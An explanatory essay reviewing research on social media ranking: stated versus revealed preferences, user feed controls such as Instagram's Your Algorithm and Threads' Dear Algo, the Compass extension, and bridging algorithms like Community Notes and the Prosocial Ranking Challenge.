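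Changes to ranking have less effect on the answers to broader questions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, they typically shift measures such as well-being and political polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. On a ten-point scale where people's answers typically lie two points from the average, 0.05 standard deviations is a tenth of a point. Reliably detecting an effect of that size takes more than 6,000 people in each group. Facebook's survey of 100,000 people could have detected a considerably smaller effect, so the 2018 change probably did very little for average well-being within six months.

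An average can hide a large effect on a few people. A 1% change overall may be a 10% change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest. These experiments also don't measure what happens when the people who make posts and videos adapt to a new ranking. Narrow aims are easier to achieve. One platform said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it hard to improve well-being in general.

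### What a company stands to gain

Promoting quality can be profitable, but the benefit often appears too slowly for an ordinary trial to detect. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the holdout group. A trial of a week or two, the usual length before a launch, would probably have shown only the loss. Facebook's two-year test of weaker quality terms showed the reverse, an early gain followed by a loss. Neither case shows whether serving users' own idea of a good evening is profitable, but both suggest that a company interested only in profit should run longer tests.

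Facebook's leaders made a similar argument in 2018 when they accepted the loss of two minutes a day. Zuckerberg told investors that people who care about something are willing to see advertisements to experience it. In February 2026 he defended the company on related grounds in a Los Angeles trial, where a 20-year-old woman said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. Good Morning America (2026) reported that her lawyer produced a 2016 email from Zuckerberg about raising time spent by 12% over three years, and that Zuckerberg replied, "we changed that". California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* quotes the reasoning behind the change: "if something is valuable, people will do it more". According to Fortune (2026), the jury found Meta and Google liable for harm, and the plaintiff received $6 million.

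Zuckerberg's assumption may often be true, but the converse does not follow. Kleinberg and colleagues show with their model that people also do more of something when it is merely hard to stop. A company that judges its surveys by retention will keep the questions whose answers help it bring people back, and in Meta's comparison, "Was this video worth your time?" did not help predict who would return. The company has good reason to use Joan's answers as long as the videos she values also keep her watching. If she would rather watch less and draw more, acting on her answers costs it advertising revenue, and the published experiments give it no commercial reason to accept that loss.

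## Experiments that rank by ideal or stated preferences

Meta's survey models adjust a ranking that is still based mostly on predicted behaviour. Academic researchers have tested rankings based only on people's answers. They can't change a platform's feed from the inside, so they have used short lists of articles, copies of people's timelines and imitation feeds.

### One article, chosen in two ways

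Poruz Khambatta and three colleagues made the most direct comparison, in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. Participants rated how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each one, on a 100-point scale. They also rated how likely they were to read each article now and to save it for later. For ten of the articles, the researchers trained one set of models to predict the actual ratings and another to predict the ideal ratings. The models' only inputs were a person's read-now and save-for-later ratings of the other 42.

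In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated those 42 articles, and the system recommended one of the remaining ten. It randomly assigned each participant to get the article with the highest predicted actual rating, the one with the highest predicted ideal rating, or a random one. For many participants, the same article ranked highest on both predictions, so the main analysis covers only the 2,504 for whom the top articles differed. The ideal models were more likely to recommend personal finance tips, for example, while the actual models were more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

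| Outcome | Actual | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Answers in all rows except the first and last are on a seven-point scale. People enjoyed the ideal articles less but were more glad to have read them. Khambatta and colleagues registered eleven predictions before collecting the data, and ten held.

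The ideal recommendations did worse than the top row suggests. Participants had to read something, and anyone who turned down the recommendation expected an article drawn at random from a set of ten. Three-fifths of the people offered their ideal article preferred the random article. On a real feed, Joan could also keep scrolling until she reached the gossip.

Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen. This kept the comparison fair by including the opinions of unwilling readers. But it also means that many of the people who felt better off would not have read the article in ordinary life. The researchers found no difference in benefits between willing and unwilling readers.

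The check did find one difference among people who had declined the recommendation. Those who then had to read an ideal article said they were more likely to read similar articles in future than those who had to read an actual one. Willing readers showed no such difference. Perhaps one drawing lesson, watched against her inclination, would make Joan more willing to watch a second. The evidence is thin, because nobody had predicted the result, it was on the edge of statistical significance, and it measured only what people said they would do.

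The choice of articles probably enlarged all these effects. Khambatta and colleagues picked the ten articles partly because they produced large gaps between actual and ideal ratings, whereas an ordinary feed would contain many items with no such gap.

The models were also not very good at identifying how one person's ideals differed from another's. In the training data, the articles they picked as ideal had an average ideal rating of 68.3, while giving everyone the single article with the highest average would have scored 65.1. For actual preferences, personalisation raised the average rating by twice as much, from 52.5 to 59.1. Yet people disagreed widely about the most popular ideal article, so their ideals did differ. Khambatta and colleagues conclude that recommenders could move people toward "their own unique ideals", but their experiment comes closer to showing that people appreciate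 an article that most readers consider worthwhile.

For a company, the result is mixed. The share of people who chose the recommended article fell by nearly a quarter, while the amount people said they would pay rose by 35 cents a month. Nobody actually paid, and in a pilot study almost half the participants said they would pay nothing.

### Twitter timelines judged tweet by tweet

Smitha Milli, who had earlier used Twitter's "See less often" button as an anchor, led a study of people's own timelines, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). In February 2023, the team collected two lists of tweets from each of 806 users in the United States. One list held the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the other held the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.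 Participants saw the tweets in mixed order and answered yes, no or indifferent to whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one on Twitter.

Overall, people rated the engagement-ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, equivalent to one tweet in 43 moving from "indifferent" to "yes". For political tweets, they rated the engagement-ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower, equivalent to about one tweet in 15 moving the other way. In an earlier version of the paper, by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), both timelines averaged about 0.5 on a scale where "yes" is 1, "indifferent" is 0 and "no" is −1, so people wanted a good deal of what either one offered.

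Twitter's internal experiments had already found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. In Milli's audit, users valued the tweets chosen by engagement ranking about as much as those in the chronological timeline, but they valued the political tweets less. They also judged the political tweets' authors to be angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations.

Milli and colleagues then built a hypothetical timeline for each participant based on stated preferences. They pooled the participant's two lists, sorted the tweets by the participant's answers and kept the top ten. The result contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement timeline, and it was less partisan. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the participant's political opponents. Hostility toward the participant's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side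 stayed about the same.

Because there were only three possible answers, many tweets tied, and the team had broken the ties at random. When they instead favoured tied tweets without hostility toward political opponents, the timeline became much less hostile and did not show readers more of their own side. This improvement is easy to make, but the researchers, rather than the users, chose the tie-breaking rule.

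The pool of tweets may also explain part of the result. It held about twenty tweets per person, half of them selected for engagement, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. The simulation also had an advantage over any real platform because it used each person's actual answer about each tweet instead of a prediction. Nobody scrolled through the re-ranked timeline, so the study doesn't show whether people would have liked it as a whole or come back to it.

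The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. When asked to name up to two main subjects of the tweets they had seen, about 60% named politics and 19% named hobbies. The audit therefore provides more evidence about political content than about hobby content.

### Ranking by values instead of items

People can answer only so many questions about individual posts. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead asked people about their general values and used a language model to apply the answers to posts. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic human values, which includes achievement, tradition, caring and pleasure. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with values that tend to conflict on opposite sides.

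The language model GPT-4o gives each post a score from 0 to 6 for every value, according to how strongly the post supports it. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1. A post's total is

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where each w is the user's weight for a value and each v is the post's score for it. The system then sorts the posts by their totals.

Suppose Joan gives a weight of 1 to "independent thoughts", which the system defines as the freedom to cultivate one's own ideas and abilities, and −0.5 to pleasure. If the drawing lesson scores 4 for independent thoughts and 2 for pleasure, its total is 3. A gossip clip that scores 0 and 5 gets −2.5, so it ranks below the lesson. But a post by someone boasting about being self-taught might score 6 and 0, which would rank it above the lesson even though it teaches Joan nothing. This can happen because the method measures whether a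 post expresses a value, not whether it helps the reader live by it.

The researchers tested whether people could recognise the values in the resulting feeds. In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values, then saw two versions of their own X feed side by side, one ranked by a value they held strongly and one ranked by X. They correctly identified the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 89.7% for feeds ranked by caring but only 47.1% for feeds ranked by avoiding upsetting others.

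In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Recognition was 72.6% for those who changed one slider and 61.5% for those who changed more. Someone with several priorities could therefore have trouble telling whether the system was following those priorities.

The value-ranked feeds were almost unrelated to X's order. On a measure where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average was 0.06 for the 47 people who could move every slider. A feed sorted alphabetically would also be unrelated to X's, so this result does not by itself support Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' conclusion that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. A better reason for concern is that pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in the X feeds. The re-ranked feeds gained most in values that concern the welfare of others.

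Neither experiment tested whether people were better off with the new feed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues argue that people must first be able to recognise the change, since a control with no visible effect is useless. But a person could ask for a feed full of posts about achievement, recognise it as what they asked for, and still find it exhausting within days.

In a related project, *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) draws 78 values from six earlier lists. In a test with 257 people, the full library let users describe what they wanted more precisely than any single list did. The team left out any value that a model could not detect in a single post, such as diversity of content. Such a system would also miss the progression in a course that moves from easy drawing exercises to harder ones, because no single post shows it.

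### Are the answers only self-image?

The experiment by Khambatta and colleagues can't rule out that people reported the preferences they want others to think they have. Someone who thinks finance tips are respectable may say she would ideally read them, and then report that the time was well spent, whether or not she learned anything. The only behaviour the study recorded was the choice to read, and people chose to read less often when recommendations followed their ideal preferences.

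There is some evidence that people know their own tastes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, used data from the film site MovieLens, which had asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. Members' forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings they later gave. The correlation was 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger recommenders that the researchers trained on the same ratings. Members might have rated films to match their earlier forecasts, so the researchers also looked at films that members had rated years before and then reported as unseen. Forecasts for these still had a correlation of 0.67 with the old ratings, which the forecasts could not have influenced.

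The results come from a small and willing group. Members ignored 98.8% of the prompts, and only 551 of the 26,020 forecasts led to a usable later rating. More importantly, members were predicting how much they would like a film. Liking fell when Khambatta and colleagues recommended articles based on people's ideal preferences, so predicting it accurately doesn't show that people are right about what they ought to watch.

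General statements of interest also carry some information. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of personalised news recommenders, compared what 698 users said interested them with what they clicked. The stated interests included the most-clicked category for 77% of users but missed much of what else they clicked. Clicks are an odd standard for judging ideal preferences, though, because the two are supposed to differ.

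In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to keep self-image from influencing participants' answers. The 20 participants, aged 19 to 24, first had a minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources but had engaged with them no more than with unreliable ones. In interviews, each participant then built a feed for an invented character, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, so that nobody had to defend their own habits.

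The feeds they built drew mostly on trustworthy sources and mixed political viewpoints about as much as a feed ranked by engagement. In the Twitter audit, by contrast, ranking by stated preferences showed users fewer posts from the other political side. But the posts on offer here were balanced by design, and only 20 people took part. Choosing for an invented character may reduce the wish to look good, but it shows what people think someone else's feed should contain, which is not necessarily what they want in their own.

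### Longer trials

People may find one article worthwhile but tire of similar ones after reading many. The experiment by Khambatta and colleagues could not test this because it involved a single recommendation, and the longer trials that followed did not repeat its comparison of ideal with actual preferences.

Two of the experiments compared X's algorithmic feed with the chronological one. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) tracked users for three weeks and restricted each to one of the two timelines in the second week. This changed users' behaviour but had little effect on their opinion of the platform. The algorithmic timeline carried less news, and that news was less extreme and slightly more reliable. This complicates the finding by Milli and colleagues that engagement ranking favours partisan tweets, although their study covered all tweets, not just news.

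The other trial lasted seven weeks in 2023 and involved 4,965 users. According to PsyPost (2026), the algorithmic feed moved users' political opinions to the right. If a feed can change opinions that quickly, it may also change what people say they want to see. A recommender that ranks by stated preferences would then learn partly from its own effects, the same loop that Lerman describes for behaviour. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) re-ranked feeds for 9,386 people, but mainly to reduce polarization.

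Trials that start from what people say they want have been small or inconclusive. Users of *Compass* (2026) rated their time as better spent than a comparison group did, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Bonsai* (2025), 15 people on the social network Bluesky spent several weeks with feeds built from their own written descriptions. They found new material and filtered out posts they didn't want, but doing so took more effort than they were used to.

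Asking people what they want may also change their preferences. For *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed people about what they wanted before building feeds for them. Participants liked the posts in these feeds more than those in a baseline feed, but they also seemed to become more exacting, probably because they had to work out what they did and didn't want. If an interviewer asked Joan which drawing lessons she would like, her preference might become more definite.

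## Controls and prompts that let people steer their feeds

In those experiments, researchers asked the questions and built the feeds. Since late 2025, several large platforms have let users give instructions themselves, so Joan can type "more drawing lessons, less celebrity gossip" into an app and see whether her feed changes.

Cunningham and colleagues define a user control as a setting that affects the ranking or visibility of future items. This includes following an account, blocking a person and muting a word. A control can look exactly like an item-level survey, because platforms have used the phrases "see more" and "see less" for both.

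### How an instruction enters the ranking

The simplest instruction is a filter, which removes items the system would otherwise have shown. Joan could mute the word "celebrity", though a gossip clip that never uses the word would still get through. In 2025 TikTok added filters that also catch related words, so someone who blocks "remodeling" no longer sees "renovation" either, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026). Other filters come from outside the platform, such as Topic Feeds' *Filtered feeds*, which offers versions of Bluesky's feeds without the topics and tones a reader dislikes. But filters can only remove items, so whatever ranked next fills the gap, which for Joan might be a prank video.

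Other instructions change an item's score. Meta said in a statement quoted by Social Media Today that pressing "Show More" on a Reel temporarily raises the ranking score of that video and others like it, while "Show Less" temporarily lowers them. If each press were worth one point, Joan could press "Show Less" on gossip and "Show More" on drawing, and the lesson would come first because the clip would fall from 3.62 points to 2.62 and the lesson would rise from 2.13 to 3.13.

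When Joan requests a topic that is new to her feed, the request must affect candidate generation as well as scores. If she writes the request in her own words, a language model first has to interpret it.

### The controls of 2025 and 2026

Instagram launched "Your Algorithm" for Reels in December 2025 and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), users see an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence their recommendations. They can add topics and choose which ones to see more or less of, and the changes apply across the app. Posts recommended because of one of these topics carry a label such as "From Running", which users can tap to change the preference.

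A reporter who tried the feature for Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* was surprised at how quickly the recommendations adjusted, although Instagram tagged a skiing clip as "snowboarding". The feature lets people choose topics, but the reporter could not ask for fewer ads. *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026) points out that users also cannot ask for more posts from the accounts they follow.

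Topics can also be too broad. TikTok has sliders for subjects such as sports, food and "Creative arts", which covers painting, drawing, graphic design and art tutorials. If Joan raised that slider, a time-lapse of a finished portrait would fit the topic just as well as a beginner's lesson.

Typed requests can be more precise. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, they began as a joke among users who were annoyed by irrelevant posts and wrote pleas to the algorithm (Small, *Threads Turns 'Dear Algo' Meme Into Official Feature*, 2026). In February 2026 Meta made these requests an official feature. A user writes "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what she wants more or less of, and her feed changes for three days. Anyone who reposts the request gets the same change (Meta, *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*, 2026). In June Threads added "Your Algo", which keeps requests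 private and lets people choose whether they last one, three or seven days.

Threads turns down some requests. Its head, Connor Hayes, said in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that this happens mainly when a person asks for something the app doesn't allow or recommend, or when Threads doesn't have enough posts on the subject. The second reason could exclude obscure crafts that a person would struggle to find without help.

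Facebook followed on October 13, 2026, with a chatbot prompt where users can describe what they want in the main feed and Reels. When someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what she liked or disliked about it, according to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). Her answer could make the button press less ambiguous. For example, Joan might reject a drawing lesson because the teacher talks too fast. Without the follow-up question, Facebook might conclude that she had lost interest in drawing.

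### When an instruction conflicts with later behaviour

Christoph Trattner, who researches news recommenders, asks what happens when people tell a feed what they want and then behave differently. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (2026) he imagines someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend awaits test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing stories about the illness because the reader behaved like someone interested in it. Telling the feed to stop may not be enough, because Meta combines Facebook users' instructions with its existing signals, and TikTok says its topic controls do not remove a subject entirely.

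Joan's two button presses put the lesson 0.51 points ahead of the clip. Expected watching time earns four points a minute, so the clip would regain the lead if its expected time rose by eight seconds. Joan could easily cause that by watching the gossip that still reaches her, overriding her own instruction without noticing.

On Threads, the instruction expires after three days. Hayes said that engaging with many of the requested posts should teach the main algorithm to keep showing them, so whether they continue to appear depends on the user's behaviour. That suits someone who wants basketball posts during a tournament better than it suits Joan, who finds the early exercises boring. If she skipped the lessons for three days, the algorithm would probably not keep showing them.

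Trattner proposes that a pause or removal should last for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it. People should also be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing their other settings, and platforms should explain what will replace it in the feed. A general reset doesn't do this, since Instagram's recommendations start adapting to behaviour again immediately after one.

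A binding instruction can be inconvenient. Joan might ban gossip after a late night and then be unable to follow what her sister is talking about. Trattner allows for this by distinguishing a firm removal from a softer "show less", which could still adapt to behaviour, and by leaving search unaffected. His rules also seem easy to check, since an auditor could ban a topic for a month and see whether it returned early.

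It is harder to tell whether a platform has honoured a request for *more* of something. If Joan skips ten drawing lessons in a row, the lessons may have been bad, or she may have been tired or may no longer want to draw. The platform could annoy her by continuing to show lessons, but if it stops, it is again relying on her behaviour instead of her request.

European law leaves most decisions about these controls to platforms. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. The largest platforms must also offer a version of their recommenders that does not rely on profiling. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further and recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects, but Trattner notes that the guidelines are voluntary.

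### Why few people use controls

Even a binding control helps only the people who use it. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that controls over ranking often get little use, but that their use correlates well with quality measures and survey answers. Platforms can therefore learn from these controls even when people rarely use them. *Compass* cites research finding that only a small fraction of people build a custom feed on platforms that allow it. Many never find the settings, and others change them once and forget them.

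Defaults also affect people who never change their settings. According to figures attributed to Meta without a confirmed source, only 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. If the figures are right, very few people sought out the setting, but some of the 35% may have kept it only because they never noticed it. Hiding like counts changes only what appears beside a post, not which posts people see.

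### Training a feed by behaving differently

Many people who never open a settings page still try to influence their recommendations through ordinary behaviour. They like a video to get more of the same, or skip one they would enjoy because they don't want ten others like it.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, describe the difference with a simple model. A user responds to an item Z with a behaviour B and gets a benefit U(Z, B). A naive user chooses whichever behaviour brings the most benefit now. A strategic user considers how the algorithm will react and chooses the behaviour with the largest expected total over T rounds:

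U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

Suppose watching tonight's gossip clip is worth 1 to Joan. If she skips it, tomorrow's feed will bring two drawing lessons worth 1 each. If she watches it, tomorrow's feed will bring two more gossip clips, worth only 0.4 each because she is partly tired of them. Watching gives her a total of 1.8 and skipping gives her 2. If Joan is strategic, she skips a clip she would have enjoyed, and the platform records a lack of interest.

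To test whether people behave this way, Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people. They told half the participants to expect personalised recommendations at the end, and the other half only that the study would learn about people's musical preferences. Everyone first listened as they normally would. In a second session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned their tastes. The descriptions changed what people believed but not how the player chose songs, so differences in behaviour could not have come from differences in the recommendations.

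Participants who read that the algorithm mainly considered likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who read that it mainly considered listening time. Expecting personalised recommendations also changed behaviour on almost every measure, which makes it less likely that participants were just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The descriptions drew attention to the algorithm, and people may think about it less when they use a music app at home. However, nearly half of the participants reported behaving strategically on their own platforms, some by using private browsing or keeping separate accounts for different moods.

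Strategic behaviour makes it harder to infer preferences from logs. A like may mean "I enjoyed this" or "send me more", and people can enjoy a guilty pleasure without wanting more of it. If people also change their behaviour whenever they form a new theory of the algorithm, data collected under one ranking system may mislead engineers designing another. For users, steering a feed this way is laborious and depends on guessing correctly how the algorithm works.

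### How Compass works

Aadit Barua, Leijie Wang and Amy Zhang automated this kind of training in *Compass*, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts. It works in four steps.

1. **Stating a preference.** The user enters a title, such as "drawing lessons", and chooses "See More" or "Avoid". Compass uses a language model to write a rubric, a short list of the kinds of video that belong under the title. It also suggests preferences during scrolling. If someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, Compass may offer to create an "Avoid" preference for games.

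2. **Refining the rubric.** YouTube loads a queue of videos before the viewer reaches them, which gives Compass time to examine each one's title, description and three still images. A language model turns these into a written description, and the system measures how closely the description resembles the rubric. When a match is uncertain, Compass asks the user whether the video belongs. Each answer becomes an example, and the rubric changes to fit it.

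3. **Simulating engagement.** If fewer than 6% of the videos from the last 48 hours match a "See More" preference, Compass searches for suitable ones, then plays and likes them in a background tab. YouTube's recommender treats this activity as the user's own.

4. **Editing the feed.** YouTube may respond slowly or not at all, so Compass can also insert a matching video when the user swipes. It deletes videos that match an "Avoid" preference before they appear.

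The 6% floor is one answer to Trattner's question. Even if Joan skipped drawing lessons all week, Compass would keep searching for more until she changed the preference. The paper suggests that a parent could use the same technique, simulated engagement, to shape a child's feed.

### What fifteen people could show

In the 10-day trial, eight people used Compass and seven used a simpler version. The simpler version had the same kind of preference page and filters, but gave no prompts and simulated engagement only when someone created a preference or pressed a button. Participants watched on their own computers in up to five half-hour sessions.

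| Measure | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Videos matching a "See More" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watching time spent on them | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Background simulations, per person | 21.5 | 5.9 |

The first difference was too consistent to dismiss as luck. In 50 of the 56 possible pairings of a Compass user with someone from the other group, the Compass user had the higher share of matching videos. However, the groups also differed in ways unrelated to the software. Five of the seven people with the simpler version normally used social media for at least two hours a day, and none of the Compass users did. Heavy users may scroll less selectively, which could have affected their feeds.

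The 49.3% matching figure comes from a classifier that compared videos with each person's own list, not from participants' reports of which videos they were glad to see. When participants labelled a sample of videos themselves, this type of classifier scored 0.675 on a measure that penalises both false matches and missed ones, where 1 is perfect. It also counted 19% of the videos watched with the simpler version as ones the viewer wanted to avoid, although the filter should have removed nearly all such videos. Compass selects videos in much the same way as the classifier judges them, so some of its advantage may come from videos that fit the description but aren't what the person had in mind.

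The evidence on prompts is more convincing. The seven people without prompts had an hour of training and were paid $80 each to take part, yet together they changed an existing preference only once. One forgot the system was there and called it "out of sight, out of mind". Compass users made 92 changes, 73 of them while scrolling, and rewrote text by hand for only ten. People seem willing to correct a feed when the question appears in front of them and takes one tap to answer.

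The share of matching videos was already high in the first Compass session and stayed about the same. With the simpler version, the share rose by about six percentage points a session but was still lower than Compass's at the end. A longer trial might have found a smaller gap. Most participants were aged 18 to 24 and came through personal contacts, and the researchers treat the results as suggestive.

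Participants could ask for anything, and their 154 preferences ranged from football, Minecraft and stand-up comedy to cooking, psychology and financial advice. They mostly named topics and seldom mentioned the pace of the feed or their own compulsive use of it. One man, whose feed was full of classic rock and guitar, doubted that electronic music production would ever appear there. After he added it as a preference, the videos began to appear, which he called "a big help".

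## Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree. Compass and the platforms' own controls try to find out what one person wants, while this approach also considers people unlike her. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) argue that ranking by engagement tends to reward posts that set groups against each other. They want recommenders to reward posts that increase "mutual understanding and trust across divides" instead.

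A simple engagement-based feed places a post high in Joan's feed if people similar to her liked it, regardless of what others thought. A popularity ranking counts every approval equally, while a bridging ranking also depends on which groups the approvals came from. Suppose a platform has 700 left-wing users and 300 right-wing ones. One post pleases 90% of the left and 10% of the right, or 660 people. Another pleases 60% of each group, or 600 people. The first post is more popular, but a bridging score that takes the lower of the two percentages ranks the second higher, by 60 to 10.

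Ovadya and Thorburn call this pattern *diverse approval*. It doesn't require agreement, since a conservative can find a liberal's argument fair and still reject it. Ranking by diverse approval also differs from showing people more of their opponents' posts, which may make relations worse.

There is some evidence that diverse approval indicates quality. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook study from 2020, which found that comments tended to be much better, on signs of quality that included helpful and respectful language, when a politically mixed audience engaged with them than when a like-minded one did. Several platforms at their workshop had built similar measures, and participants commonly thought that diverse engagement correlated with quality.

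### How Community Notes scores a note

The best-known bridging algorithm ranks corrections rather than posts. On X, volunteers write short notes to add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta adopted X's algorithm in 2025, and Meta's *Community Notes* page states the same requirement.

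X doesn't ask raters about their politics. It infers their viewpoints through matrix factorisation, a standard recommender technique that explains a huge table of ratings with a few numbers for each person and each item. The predicted rating of note n by rater u is

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general mean, which reflects how readily raters as a whole call notes helpful.
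- i_u is the rater term, which is higher for lenient raters.
- i_n is the note term, the helpfulness that the other terms can't explain.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, as positions on a line with zero in the middle. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

Community Notes uses that product to separate out approval that comes from a shared viewpoint, whereas an ordinary recommender would use it to find notes that suit a rater's viewpoint. Community Notes then rewards a note only for the note's own term.

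Fitting the model means searching for the numbers that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings, with a penalty for large numbers. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the current penalties as 0.15 times the square of each mean, rater or note term and 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint. Because the penalty on viewpoints is a fifth as large, viewpoint tends to account for approval where it can.

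A note is published only if its term is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets other conditions, such as a minimum margin of helpful over unhelpful ratings. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the core model labels a note unhelpful if its term is −0.08 or lower. Notes with terms between those two thresholds need more ratings.

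### Four raters and two notes

Suppose a post exaggerates a city's crime figures. One note gives the right number and mocks the author, while another only links to the police statistics. Three raters have a viewpoint of +1 and one has a viewpoint of −1. The general mean is 0.2, and all four raters are equally lenient, so their rater terms are zero. These numbers are invented, and the last two columns leave out the penalties.

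| Note | Three raters at +1 | Rater at −1 | Average rating | Note term | Note viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocking | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Plain | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The mocking note has three "helpful" votes to the plain note's two, and the same average rating. To fit the mocking note's ratings, the model must predict 1 for the raters on one side and 0 for the rater on the other. A note term of 0.30 and a viewpoint of 0.50 do this, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. The viewpoint therefore accounts for much of the majority's approval. The plain note divides the raters less, so the note term accounts for more of its approval. The plain note clears both thresholds, and the mocking note fails both.

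In practice, four ratings are far too few. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on the note term works like starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings that show no helpfulness. With the penalties included, the two note terms fall to 0.13 and 0.11. The plain note would need about 70 ratings in the same pattern to reach 0.40, and the mocking note would never reach it.

This caution keeps out notes that look good only because few people have rated them, but it also holds back good ones. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that failed only on the note term. About a third would have passed if more people had rated them the same way. Among such notes at least six months old, 44% had received no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

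X publishes only about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post appeared. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings match or exceed, on eight measures, those of several notes X has already published. In a replay of past data, this rule would have published 35,945 additional notes, and outside raters judged them about as helpful as the notes only X's system published.

The notes that do appear seem useful. Laprevotte cites studies in which notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%, and one in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. But notes have a narrower purpose than a feed, which has to select from posts of every kind.

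### Re-ranking feeds for six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested bridging and related methods on whole Facebook, Reddit and X feeds from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of five ranking methods or to a control group that kept the platforms' normal ranking. A browser extension applied the new rankings, on desktop computers only.

The main outcome was affective polarization, how much more warmly people feel toward their own party's supporters than toward the other's. The researchers measured it with a 100-point "feeling thermometer" and questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. The table shows each method's effect on polarization and on an index of people's experiences on the platforms, both in standard deviations. It also shows the effect on time spent on X, in minutes per day. An asterisk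 marks a difference that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time.

| Method | What it did | Polarization | Experiences | Minutes on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
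| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with political ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |

Taken together, the five methods reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The thermometer gap between the parties, about 40 points on average, shrank by 1.5 points, but that part of the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Trust in other people rose slightly. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. The index of experiences, which covers things such as meaningful connections and upsetting posts, fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly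 because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

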